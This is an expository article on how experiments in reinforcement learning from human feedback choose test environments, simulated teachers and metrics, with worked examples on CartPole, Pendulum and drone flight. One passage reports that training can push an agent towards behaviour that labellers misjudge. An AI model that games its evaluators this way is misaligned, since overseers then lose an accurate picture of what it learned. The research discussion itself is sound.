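# Choosing and justifying test environments in experiments on learning from human feedback

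## How experiments on learning from human feedback are built

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer program, the agent, using people's judgements of its behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a variant of reinforcement learning in which human feedback replaces an engineer's reward function. It is best known for fine-tuning large language models, but researchers also apply it to games, simulated bodies and robots. People make mistakes and disagree, so many experiments test how much wrong feedback a method can tolerate. Most of these experiments use small simulated tasks, called environments, and a program gives the feedback instead of people.

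*The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports a typical result. Páez Franco used comparisons between short pieces of behaviour to train an agent to swing a pendulum upright, and reversed each comparison with a probability of 25%. The agent did about as well as one trained without reversals. A permutation test, which shuffles the two agents' scores to see how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large, gave p = 0.476. The result could be summarized as showing that the method tolerates 25% wrong labels.

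That headline result leaves out five choices, and changing any of them can change the answer. One is the amount of error, since 40% reversals did clear harm (p = 0.0001). Another is the learning method. The program tolerated 25% reversals when it asked about the pairs it was least certain of, but not when it picked pairs at random. A third is the environment. In two harder tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs, 25% reversals did significant harm under both ways of picking pairs. Páez Franco therefore found tolerance in only one of the six combinations tried at 25%, and concludes in the thesis that the method copes badly with conflicting feedback.

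The kind of error is easier to overlook. Páez Franco gave every comparison the same chance of reversal. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated running animal with 40% of the labels wrong. Its return was about 309 when the errors were random, but about 2 when they fell on the pairs with the most similar learned rewards. The last choice is what to measure. Páez Franco compared mean rewards over the final 20 episodes, averaged over three training runs. A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, and three runs could easily miss a moderate one.

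### The feedback loop

At each step in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the return. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, a guide to a standard library of environments, shows the cycle of actions and rewards in a few lines of code for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The code distinguishes episodes that are "terminated" when the pole has fallen too far from those that are "truncated" when a fixed time limit runs out. Of the two endings, only the one caused by failure can leak information about the task to the agent.

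Somebody has to write the reward, and for most tasks people care about this is hard. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A rough formula for such a task often rewards behaviour that satisfies the formula and not the person who wrote it. Their alternative is the loop that most later experiments follow:

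1. The agent acts in the environment and the program stores what it does. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, which gives a teacher little to choose between. PEBBLE, a widely used method, therefore starts by training the agent to visit as many different states as it can.
2. The program cuts the stored behaviour into short segments and picks pairs of them. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. It can pick pairs at random, or train several reward models and pick the pairs on which their predictions vary most. The second option, active selection, sounds better, but Christiano and colleagues found that it made some tasks worse.
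3. A teacher looks at each pair and says which segment is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. The program discards pairs of the last sort.
4. The program fits a reward model, a neural network that assigns a score to every state and action, so that its scores agree with the teacher's answers.
5. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores in place of a reward from the environment.
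6. The improved agent produces new behaviour, the teacher compares new pairs, and the cycle repeats until the budget of comparisons runs out.

Experiments differ in how closely they interweave these steps. Christiano and colleagues ran acting, comparing and fitting in parallel. PEBBLE alternates between them and, after each update of the reward model, rescores everything the agent has done so far, because the old scores no longer apply. Páez Franco finished fitting the reward models before training the agents on them. Two papers that both report testing "learning from human feedback" can therefore have tested rather different procedures.

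### Fitting the reward model

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Let r̂ be the reward model's score for one step and R̂(A) the sum of its scores over segment A. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / [exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)]

Only the gap between the two sums matters. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, added up over all comparisons:

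loss = −[y · log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) · log P(B ≻ A)]

Here y is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the current reward model scores the three steps of segment A at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and those of segment B at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 2.0 and 1.0, a gap of 1, so the model predicts that the teacher will choose A with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73. If the teacher chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the teacher chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is the difference between prediction and label, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. On a pair that the model already ranks correctly, one wrong label therefore roughly cancels three right ones.

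The same arithmetic explains why learning can tolerate some random errors. If a teacher would always choose A but a quarter of the labels are reversed, the loss on that pair is lowest when the predicted probability of A is 0.75, which means a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. At 40% reversals the best gap is about 0.4, and at 50% it is zero. Random reversals shrink the gap without changing the order, provided there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out. Real experiments have hundreds or thousands of comparisons, spread over pairs that rarely recur.

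If the segments have equal length, adding the same constant to every step's score does not change the formula's result, so comparisons cannot determine the level of the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues normalize it to an average of zero. But the level matters in an environment where failure ends the episode. If all scores are positive, the agent gains by staying alive, and if all are negative, it gains by ending the episode early.

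The other detail is an allowance for mistakes. Under the plain formula, a teacher almost never errs when one segment is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability P to 0.9P + 0.05. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so 10% random answers means 5% wrong answers, a distinction that matters when papers quote error rates. The adjustment also caps the loss from a single label at about 3, while the plain formula has no cap.

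### Simulated teachers

Collecting human comparisons is slow. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. On simulated robots, each of the paper's results with human labels comes from one training run, while the curves for simulated labels average five runs.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons, used up to 2,000 comparisons per run on its walking tasks, with ten runs per condition and six kinds of teacher. At four seconds a comparison, the maximum would take about 130 hours of human labour for one method in one environment. Páez Franco, working to a thesis deadline, also cited the time human labelling takes as the reason for using no human data.

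Most experimenters write a simulated teacher, a program that compares two segments of the agent's behavior and picks the one that earns more of the environment's built-in reward (the true reward, which the agent never sees). A simulated teacher is fast, and it lets the experimenter set the error rate exactly and score the trained agent on the same true reward. Neither is possible with real people, because nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head. However, a simulated teacher works only in environments where somebody has already written a reward, and those environments need human feedback least.

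A teacher that is always right is not a realistic one. Lee and colleagues answered this with a single program that has several adjustable faults. It draws its preference from a Bradley–Terry formula over the true reward r,

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r(A, t)) / [exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r(A, t)) + exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r(B, t))]

where t counts the steps of a segment of length H. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment: at β = 0 the answers are coin tosses, and as β grows without limit the better segment always wins. A value of γ below 1 gives early steps less weight. After drawing an answer, the program reverses it with probability ε, the flip rate.

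The table lists the six standard teachers. Its last column shows how each one responds to the same invented pair of segments. Segment A earns true rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 (sum 1.7), and segment B earns 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 (sum 1.6). The current agent averages a reward of 0.5 per step.

| Teacher | Setting | What it does | Answer for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Picks the larger sum | A |
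| Stochastic | β = 1 | Draws from the formula | A with probability 0.52 |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Reverses the oracle's answer one time in ten | A with probability 0.90 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives later steps more weight | B |
| Skipping | Threshold at 10% of what the current agent earns in an average segment | Gives no answer if both sums fall below the threshold | A |
| Tie-calling | Same threshold, applied to the gap | Calls a tie if the sums differ by less than the threshold | Tie |

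Each teacher departs from the oracle in one respect only, so that an experimenter can see the effect of each fault separately. (The appendix of *B-Pref* prints ε = 0 for the mistaken teacher, evidently a slip, since that would make it the oracle.)

The faults in the table affect the labels in different ways. The skipping and tie-calling teachers withhold labels but never give wrong ones, and on a four-legged walking task Lee and colleagues found their answers more useful than the oracle's. The myopic teacher errs in a consistent direction because it gives later steps more weight. In a 50-step segment, the length *B-Pref* uses for walking, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. The mistaken teacher errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, while the stochastic teacher errs mainly on close pairs, where a wrong answer does little harm.

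The stochastic teacher's error rate also depends on the scale of the environment's reward. With β = 1, the teacher answers wrongly 27% of the time when the gap in true reward is 1, and almost never when it is 10. Multiplying an environment's reward by ten therefore makes the same teacher nearly faultless. Lee and colleagues addressed this problem for skipping and ties by basing those thresholds on the agent's current reward, but they left β fixed. Results "with the stochastic teacher" in two environments can therefore involve quite different error rates.

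*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) credits *B-Pref* as the first benchmark to evaluate preference-based methods consistently without expensive human feedback. Later work builds on it. For example, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) trains on a scripted teacher and takes its feedback schedule from the same research group. Robustness here means how little performance falls when the feedback contains a stated kind and amount of error, and researchers now usually test it with a teacher that makes mistakes. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters out suspect labels during training, and Li and colleagues credit it with good performance when up to 30% of labels are flipped.

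Li and colleagues also generalise the flip rate by replacing the constant ε with a function of the pair, so that errors can become more likely when, for example, two segments look alike. The mistaken teacher is the special case in which this function is constant.

### Normalised return

Returns from different environments have different units. A return of 300 is excellent in one task and poor in the next. To compare them, Lee and colleagues divide:

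normalised return = average return of the agent trained on feedback / average return of an agent trained on the true reward

If training on the true reward earns 900 and training on an oracle's comparisons earns 720, the normalised return is 0.8. If the teacher's mistakes lower the 720 to 630, the normalised return falls to 0.7, a loss of a tenth of the reference performance. According to Xie, Zhang and colleagues in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, the loss in *B-Pref* reached 20% at a 10% error rate. The normalised return can also exceed 1. Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was already high for behaviour that led to true reward only later.

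Normalised return, a ratio of two returns, is misleading when returns are negative, as in Pendulum. With error-free labels, Páez Franco's agents reached about −11,500 under active selection and −14,550 under random selection. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.27, which suggests that random selection did 27% better when it did worse. The ratio also has no fixed value that marks an absence of learning, because an untrained agent rarely earns exactly zero. A normalised return of 0.2 may therefore mean some learning in one task and none in another. For robot manipulation, Lee and colleagues instead report the share of attempts that succeed.

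Training runs vary a lot with the random seed, so the averaging method affects the reported result. Lee and colleagues, and later Cao and colleagues, report the interquartile mean, which discards the best quarter and worst quarter of runs and averages the rest. This prevents one unusual run from dominating the average, but it can hide that a method fails completely in one run out of five. Li and colleagues report a plain mean and standard deviation over five runs.

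### The usual environments

The table lists the common environments in rough order of difficulty. Most are control tasks, in which the agent moves a simulated body or device.

| Environment | State | Actions | Reward | Episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | The square the agent occupies | Move to a neighbouring square | Usually a payment at the goal, often with a small cost per step | At the goal or a step limit |
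| CartPole | 4 numbers: position and speed of the cart, angle and angular speed of the pole | Push left or right | +1 for every step | Pole beyond 12°, cart beyond 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps |
| Pendulum | 3 numbers: direction and angular speed | One torque, on a continuous scale | A penalty for distance from upright, speed and effort | Time limit only |
| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers: position, motion, tilt, leg contact | Fire one of three engines or none | Progress towards a gentle landing, less fuel; large bonus or penalty at the end | Crash, leaving the area, or coming to rest |
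| Bipedal Walker | 24 numbers: body, joints, distance sensors | 4 joint torques | Forward progress less effort; penalty for falling | Fall or end of the course |
| Walker and Quadruped (DeepMind Control Suite) | Positions and speeds of the body's parts | 6 torques for Walker, 12 controls for Quadruped | 0 to 1 per step for posture and speed | Time limit only |
| Robot manipulation (Meta-World) | Positions of gripper, object and goal | Move the gripper, open or close it | Progress towards the goal; success recorded separately | Time limit |
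| Atari games | Screen images | Joystick and button | Change in game score | Game over |
| Text generation | The prompt and the text so far | The next word or word fragment | None built in; a reward model scores the answer | End marker or length limit |

Researchers often begin with the simplest environments to check that their code works. *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, another Delft thesis, starts with a simple learning method in a grid, then moves to harder environments.

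Páez Franco separates an environment's difficulty into the size of the state and action spaces, the complexity of the motion, and whether reward arrives steadily or only now and then. An environment can be harder in one of these respects and easier in another. For example, CartPole has a larger state than Pendulum but a simpler choice of actions. Its reward is also the same number at every step, so a reward model has hardly anything to learn. The usual ordering of environments by difficulty mainly reflects how hard it is to control a body, which is separate from how hard it is to learn what people want from it.

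The number of comparisons also tends to increase down the table. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, and Lee and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 for walking and 20,000 for manipulation. An experimenter who moves from an easy environment to a hard one while keeping the flip rate fixed has usually changed the amount of feedback too.

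Environments with the same name can differ between experiments. In the version documented on Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, every step earns +1, so returns cannot be negative. Li and colleagues report CartPole returns between about −22 and −2,237, so their version must score behaviour differently. Páez Franco changed all three Delft environments to run for exactly 3,500 steps so that episode length could not reveal the task, and Christiano and colleagues modified their robot tasks for a similar reason. In Páez Franco's Lunar Lander, a crash no longer ends the episode, so returns cannot be compared with those from the standard task.

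Text differs from everything above it in the table because nobody has a formula for a good answer, so there is no true reward from which to simulate labels and no reference agent for a normalised return. The problem also has a different structure. Kaufmann and colleagues devote a section of their survey to treating text generation as a bandit problem, a one-step task in which the whole answer is a single action and there is no later state to plan for.

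## Three views on which tasks to test on

Few researchers think one environment suits every purpose, but they disagree about what an experiment should establish first. Some want to know why a method fails, and they tend to use small tasks and simulated teachers. Others first want to know whether a method would work for the people who need it, so they ask for real labellers and goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A third view is that both sides should first show that results from their preferred tasks hold elsewhere, which neither has done.

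### Small tasks as instruments

Lee and colleagues concede that real human input would be the ideal test. They chose simulated teachers because they are fast and their reward is known. With paid labellers, most laboratories could afford only a few runs, so variation between random seeds could hide the differences between methods.

Lee and colleagues also chose their tasks to separate causes. The agents receive the positions and speeds of their own joints instead of camera images, and the reward is dense, meaning it gives guidance throughout the episode. With images and rare rewards, the agents would also have to learn to interpret the images and to find any reward at all, so a poor result would have three possible causes instead of one. For the same reason, each simulated teacher has only one fault. They accept that a real person may not fit any single fault, and they expect other researchers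 to combine the faults. They found that two leading methods did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. Because the tasks and methods were the same in both cases, the wrong labels must account for the difference.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, make the most complete case for simple tasks. They compare these tasks to unit tests, the small checks programmers write for individual functions. A unit test is less realistic than running the whole program, but it is fast and reliable, and a failure shows where the fault is. They consider complex benchmarks slow, unreliable and unable to isolate failures. They propose that each task test one thing and be as simple as possible, and that the whole set cover many abilities.

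Two of Freire and colleagues' tasks have three states each and differ only in the sign of the reward. In the first, every step earns +1, so the agent should keep going. In the second, every step earns -1, so it should end the episode at once. The researchers ran three implementations of the same algorithm, which learns by imitating demonstrations. Two of them matched an expert on the first task but did worse than random behaviour on the second. The third failed on the first task and succeeded on the second. Each implementation had a built-in bias about ending episodes, unrelated to the demonstrations. In a walking task where a fall ends the episode, a bias towards long episodes could easily be mistaken for skill.

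They also tested the method of Christiano and colleagues, using error-free comparisons computed from the true reward. In a task called Branching, the agent must make ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time, before it earns anything. A random agent manages this about once in a thousand attempts. The method scored lower there than algorithms that learn from demonstrations, and Freire and colleagues suggest why:

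1. The program takes its pairs from the behaviour of an agent that is already pursuing the current reward model's scores.
2. If the agent stumbles on a good state that the reward model has never seen, the score there is arbitrary, and probably lower than the score of a fairly good state it knows.
3. Training then steers the agent away from the new state, so the teacher never gets to compare it with anything.

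They tried three fixes, running each 15 times on every task. Slowing down the agent's training helped a little on Branching. Making the agent act at random a tenth of the time while it gathered pairs helped more, and gave the most stable results overall. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour also helped on Branching, but did badly when the agent had to reach a goal in a large grid, apparently because the agent explored too much. In a more complex environment, the gain and the loss would have been combined in a single score and impossible to tell apart. The case study shows that small tasks can be used to locate a fault in a method. It does not measure tolerance of wrong labels, since none of the labels were wrong.

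Ivan Makarov's *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies similar reasoning to a student thesis project. Makarov compared three kinds of feedback: a score for one piece of behaviour, a preference between two pieces, and a preference that also states how much better the preferred piece is. Deep networks can make an agent's training unstable, so a failure in CartPole could come from the feedback code or from the training. Makarov therefore began with a 4×4 grid and Q-learning, a basic method that needs no deep network for the agent. The agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and the reward at each step is minus the number of moves still needed. Every episode lasts exactly ten steps.

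With 200 queries to the simulated teacher, all three kinds of feedback led to the best possible return. An agent trained on an untrained reward network failed, which confirms that the other agents succeeded because of the feedback. But since all three kinds succeeded, the task could not show which was better, so Makarov moved on to Pendulum and a CartPole variant without early termination. He gives practical reasons for choosing these two: earlier studies had used such tasks, his software supported them, and they needed 500,000 training steps, whereas simulated robots had needed 20 million.

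Because the tests took few resources, he could vary the amount of feedback as well as its quality. In one Pendulum experiment, he rounded the teacher's scores to hundreds and added errors of up to 300 points, on a range of about 1,000. This lowered the average return from −288 to −845 with 10 scores, but only from −182 to −210 with 200. An experimenter who had tried only one of these amounts would have reported either that such errors greatly reduce performance or that they hardly matter.

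Makarov acknowledges that he had no time for harder environments, which might have revealed problems that the easy ones hid, and that simulated feedback could not reflect anything missing from the built-in reward. He also raises the objection that there is no need to learn a reward from feedback if you already have it. He answers that the same procedure would accept scores that don't come from a formula. That is true, but he did not test it in his experiments.

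### Tests where people would use the method

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, base their argument on that objection. A reward is easy to write for a game but hard for a household robot, a care robot or a self-driving car, and people turn to human feedback because of these hard cases. Simulated teachers work only where somebody has already written the reward, so researchers can rarely try them on the hard cases. Kaufmann and colleagues still think every evaluation should include simulated teachers, which make comparisons between methods cheap and fair, but they deny that such comparisons are enough.

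Simulated teachers differ from people in many ways that a flip rate does not capture. People get tired, so their thousandth answer may be worse than their first. Some repeatedly press the same button to finish sooner. Others misunderstand the task and give consistently wrong answers. People also work at uneven speeds, and in one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments a labeller who departed from the usual schedule disrupted the training. When several people label, there may be no single reward against which to judge their errors. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study of language tasks by Ziegler and colleagues, who agreed with one another on only 60% of a small sample of their own tasks.

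In an example from OpenAI, labellers watching flat video could not judge depth, and the learned reward failed to capture the behaviour that the researchers wanted. A program that reads the true reward from the simulator would not make this error. Because the agent earns reward for whatever looks right to the labellers, training can also push it towards behaviour that they misjudge. The labellers' error rate then depends on the agent and may rise during training.

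Using real labellers also changes what counts as efficient. Researchers who use simulated feedback usually compare methods by the number of labels each one needs. But a person may find one method's questions much harder than another's, so the method that needs fewer labels can still take more hours. Only an experiment with people can measure how long the labelling takes them.

The weakness of the argument is that it shows a simulated teacher could mislead but gives few measurements of how much. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the effect of fatigue on this kind of feedback, and they found no measurements of response bias. Most of their evidence on both comes from research on surveys.

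Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, tried to make real labels as easy to reuse as simulated ones. They hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, and published their labels for 30 tasks. The experiments covered simulated bodies, robot hands, mazes, Atari games and driving. The workers judged clips from stored recordings. A reward model fitted to their answers then scored the recordings, and the agent learned from the scored recordings without acting in the environment. This is simpler than the usual loop because the labellers don't have to keep up with a changing agent.

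Driving is the closest of these tasks to a real use. Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward for it from eight factors, which took expertise to balance. Averaged over three scenarios, agents trained on that reward succeeded in 70% of attempts and agents trained on the crowd's comparisons in 71%, with simulated comparisons at 63%. The crowd-trained agents owed their average to left turns, where they succeeded 70% of the time against 53% for the written reward. They did worse than the written reward in the other two scenarios. Each figure averages only three runs. On the simulated walking and running bodies, the crowd's labels gave an average score of 73, against 82 for the built-in reward, with an expert at 100. (Both figures come from the algorithm that did best overall with crowd labels, combined with a simple reward network.)

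Each crowd worker in these experiments saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained, and the researchers discarded labels that fell below a threshold of accuracy on comparisons experts had already judged. In a trial on left turns, each of these measures raised accuracy, and together they brought agreement with the experts to 98%. Both are probably worth using when the goal is a usable reward. But they also remove much of the misunderstanding and disagreement that are the reason for testing with real labellers, so the good results provide little evidence about tolerance of bad labels.

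Yuan and colleagues also collected judgements of qualities that have no obvious formula, such as how human a simulated walker's gait looks. But when they tested whether the agent could meet different goals, they used speed, stride length and torso height, all of which a simulator can measure.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, moved further from the benchmarks. They trained a drone to fly a powerloop, a continuous loop in a vertical plane, first in simulation and then on a real quadrotor weighing 220 grams. For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand that favors motion along a target circle and penalizes jerky commands and leaving the plane of the circle.

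One annotator compared 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and gave usable answers for 1,000 of them. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the annotator preferred the clip with the higher written reward 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The annotator had designed the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the disagreement.

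Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula missed qualities an observer cares about, such as smoothness and timing. That may be right, but without a second annotator or repeated pairs, the figure cannot show whether the formula was poor or the annotator was inconsistent. Some of the gap may also come from what the observer missed. The researchers note that a viewer cannot see the drone's rotation rates or energy use, and that judgements depend on the camera angle.

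Even so, the result suggests that a flip rate, which reverses choices at random, would describe this annotator badly. If the written reward counted as the truth, 39% of the annotator's choices would be wrong, about the same as the 40% that clearly harmed Páez Franco's pendulum agent. Yet the drone trained on those choices flew the loop, both in simulation and in reality. The two experiments differ in method and task, so the comparison alone doesn't prove the point.

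Merk and colleagues then trained an agent to fly a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone, with no written reward, and the real drone flew that too. Advocates of real labellers have this kind of use in mind. The drawback is that there was no true reward for choosing the best version of the agent, so the annotator chose it. The result shows that the manoeuvre is possible but provides no score to compare with another method's.

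To compare their method with an older one, Merk and colleagues went back to simulated labels. Averaged over three runs each, their method earned 88% of the return of an agent trained on the written reward, and the older method earned 55%. Both figures are calculated using the written reward, which Merk and colleagues say fails to capture what people value.

### The choice of task as a claim

The third view comes from research on reinforcement learning in general. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, begin by distinguishing two uses of a simulator. An engineer who needs to control a particular robot can test a method in a simulator of that robot and check how closely the simulator matches the real robot. A researcher who reports scores on Atari games usually doesn't need an agent that plays Atari. The games stand in for some other problem, often one that is hard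 to specify, and the scores are useful only if they correlate with success on that problem.

According to Voelcker and colleagues, researchers rarely check or even argue for this. They pick environments by intuitive descriptions such as "legged robots" or "visual observations", and nobody has shown that tasks sharing such a description are alike in any way that matters to a learning method. Voelcker and colleagues propose a modest test: a method that does well in one environment should also do well in others with a similar objective. Two standard versions of a one-legged hopping robot failed this test. Results for four algorithms did not carry over from one version to the other, which makes it hard to say what other tasks either version represents.

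Voelcker and colleagues think the deeper problem is that researchers have no agreed terms for justifying an environment. They suggest starting with the field's purpose and the concrete problems in its way, then describing environments by properties relevant to those problems and tying each property to something measurable. One of their examples is the "effective horizon", a number other researchers devised to measure how hard a game is to explore. Such measures will overlap at first. In a task with camera images, for example, a measure of exploration may partly reflect how hard the images are to interpret. Voelcker and colleagues would publish rough measures anyway and correct them later, as physicists did with the concept of force.

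Neither of the other two camps fully meets this standard. Lee and colleagues explain why they use joint positions and dense rewards, but not why two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks should stand for the rest. Makarov relies partly on precedent, which doesn't explain why the task was chosen in the first place. Freire and colleagues do better because they predict that an algorithm that passes a broad enough set of small tests should perform well on general-purpose tasks. Other researchers could check this by running the same algorithms on both. Advocates of real labellers also need to justify their choice of tasks. A simulated road junction looks more like a real use than a pole on a cart does, but calling a task "realistic" relies on intuition as much as calling it a "legged robot" task does.

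The demand would stop most research if taken strictly. Voelcker and colleagues admit that it is extremely difficult to verify that a benchmark represents general intelligence, and that purposes, properties and measurements are defined in terms of one another. They ask only that an ordinary paper discuss how the chosen environments affected the design of the method. They do not say how much evidence would be enough to justify a choice, which is the hard part for an experimenter with a deadline.

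### Where the views part

The camps are closer than their experiments suggest. Freire and colleagues offer their small tasks as a complement to realistic ones, and Kaufmann and colleagues want simulated feedback in every evaluation. The dispute is over which conclusions each kind of experiment can support, and that turns on six questions of fact:

1. **Does the task need the feedback at all?** If an agent can do well without learning anything from the labels, wrong labels cannot hurt it. A test of tolerance in such a task would succeed whatever the method.
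2. **Does tolerance of wrong labels survive in harder tasks?** Small tasks are cheap enough for hundreds of runs, but a precise answer about a pendulum is of little use if it reverses for a walking robot.
3. **Do similar tasks rank methods the same way?** Even if every method does worse in a harder task, a small one could still show which method to prefer. The hopping robots give some reason for doubt.
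4. **Can simulated labels stand in for people's?** The drone annotator often disagreed with the written reward, while the filtered crowd nearly always agreed with experts. It matters how often people err, and also on which pairs.
5. **Does a good score show that the agent learned the right reward?** Users of simulated teachers score agents by the true reward, and Yuan and colleagues scored driving by its success rate. An agent might do well on either measure for the wrong reasons.
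6. **Do findings from control tasks hold for language models?** Language models differ from a pole on a cart in nearly every respect that the other questions raise.

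## Whether the task needs the feedback at all

CartPole is the clearest example of a task that an agent can solve without the feedback labels, and a few lines of arithmetic can show this.

### CartPole by hand

In Gymnasium's default CartPole, every step earns +1, including the step on which the pole tips too far. A simulated teacher that compares true rewards therefore rates any two segments of equal length as tied. For example, a 50-step segment in which the pole stands almost still earns 50, and so does one in which the pole sways more and more and passes the 12° limit on the last step.

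The faults that *B-Pref* builds into its teachers make no difference here. The myopic teacher gives later steps more weight, but it does so in both segments, so the segments still tie. The stochastic teacher picks either one with equal probability. The mistaken teacher reverses labels with probability ε, but a tie enters the loss as y = 0.5, and reversing it gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the program breaks ties at random instead, each label is still equally likely after the reversals. Raising ε from 0 to 50% therefore makes the labels no worse.

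With y = 0.5, the loss is lowest when P(A ≻ B) = 0.5, which requires equal totals. The simplest way for a reward model to give all segments equal totals is to give every step the same score, c. But the labels cannot determine c. Adding a constant k to every step's score adds 50k to both totals, and the factor exp(50k) cancels:

exp(R̂(A) + 50k) / [exp(R̂(A) + 50k) + exp(R̂(B) + 50k)] = exp R̂(A) / [exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)]

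A score of +0.1 per step therefore fits the labels exactly as well as −0.1.

If the reward network gives every step nearly the same score, c, an episode of T steps earns about cT, and the sign of c determines what the agent learns. At c = +0.1, balancing for the full 500 steps earns about 50 and falling after 10 steps earns about 1, so the agent learns to balance. At c = −0.1, the same episodes earn about −50 and −1, so it learns to fall as fast as it can. The sign comes from the network's random initial weights. Shifting the scores to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes c, but the agent's behavior still depends on the random start because it then pursues whatever small differences between states remain from those weights.

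Freire and colleagues saw this happen when they ran the preference method on their pair of three-state tasks. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than random behaviour. The researchers traced this to the ties. Every segment got the same reward, so the reward model kept its random starting values throughout training, and in such a simple task those values are sometimes right by chance.

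A robustness experiment on CartPole might compare error-free labels with a set in which 40% are reversed. In both conditions, the average return would depend on how many runs happened to start with a positive score. A significance test would probably find no difference, and the experimenter could report that the method tolerates 40% wrong labels.

Collecting more labels would not help. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that when an agent learns only from fixed-length segments of recorded behaviour, the best policy can be statistically indistinguishable from worse ones, even with unlimited data. The proof concerns learning from recorded rewards rather than from comparisons, but the difficulty is related.

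An experimenter could let the teacher compare whole episodes of different lengths. The teacher would then prefer an episode of 200 steps to one of 50, and the reward model can match that preference only if c is positive. The labels now carry information, but very little, since the agent needs only the sign of c.

Another option is a setting in Gymnasium that gives a reward of 0 for ordinary steps and −1 for the step on which the agent fails. A segment with a fall then ranks below one without. But the agent can still learn to balance without the labels, because any constant positive reward teaches it to do so as long as a fall ends the episode. The setting therefore makes the labels informative, which they are not in standard CartPole, but the agent still needs hardly any information to learn the task.

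### Endings that give the task away

Any environment that stops on success or failure is open to the second fault. Gymnasium's *Classic Control* explains that in Mountain Car, the car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. The reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. Segments of equal length tie again, at −50 each, but here the episode ends on success, so the right constant reward is negative. A positive one makes the car stay away from the summit.

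Pendulum avoids two faults found in some other test environments. Its penalty varies with the angle, speed and effort, so two segments rarely tie. Its episodes all have the same length, so a constant score adds up to the same total whatever the agent does.

| Environment | True reward per step | What ends an episode | Equal-length segments | With a positive constant, the agent learns to | With a negative constant, the agent learns to |
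|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | +1 | Failure or time limit | Always tie | Balance | Fall at once |
| CartPole, optional reward | 0, or −1 on failing | Failure or time limit | Tie unless only one contains a fall | Balance | Fall at once |
| Mountain Car | −1 | Success or time limit | Always tie | Avoid the summit | Reach the summit quickly |
| Pendulum | A varying penalty | Time limit only | Rarely tie | Nothing | Nothing |

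The maintainers of imitation, the software library that Makarov used for his harder tasks, warn that an algorithm can solve CartPole and Mountain Car by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". Ending episodes early speeds up ordinary training by cutting off stretches in which the agent's actions no longer matter. But someone has to design each ending by hand, which builds in knowledge of the task, and real tasks seldom come with such a helpful signal.

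Some algorithms are also biased towards positive or negative rewards before they have seen any data. The maintainers cite a result by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL, a method for imitating demonstrations, reached a third of expert performance without receiving any. Kostrikov and colleagues' correction for this bias makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but all of the algorithms can still exploit what episode length reveals about the reward. The maintainers therefore made the library raise an error by default when someone tries to train a preference method on episodes of varying length.

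The usual fix is to make every episode the same length. A related library, seals, has a program for this, documented in seals' *Utilities*. When the original environment signals that the episode is over, the program suppresses the signal, then repeats the last observation and gives a fixed reward at every step from then on. The reward is 0 by default in the library's code.

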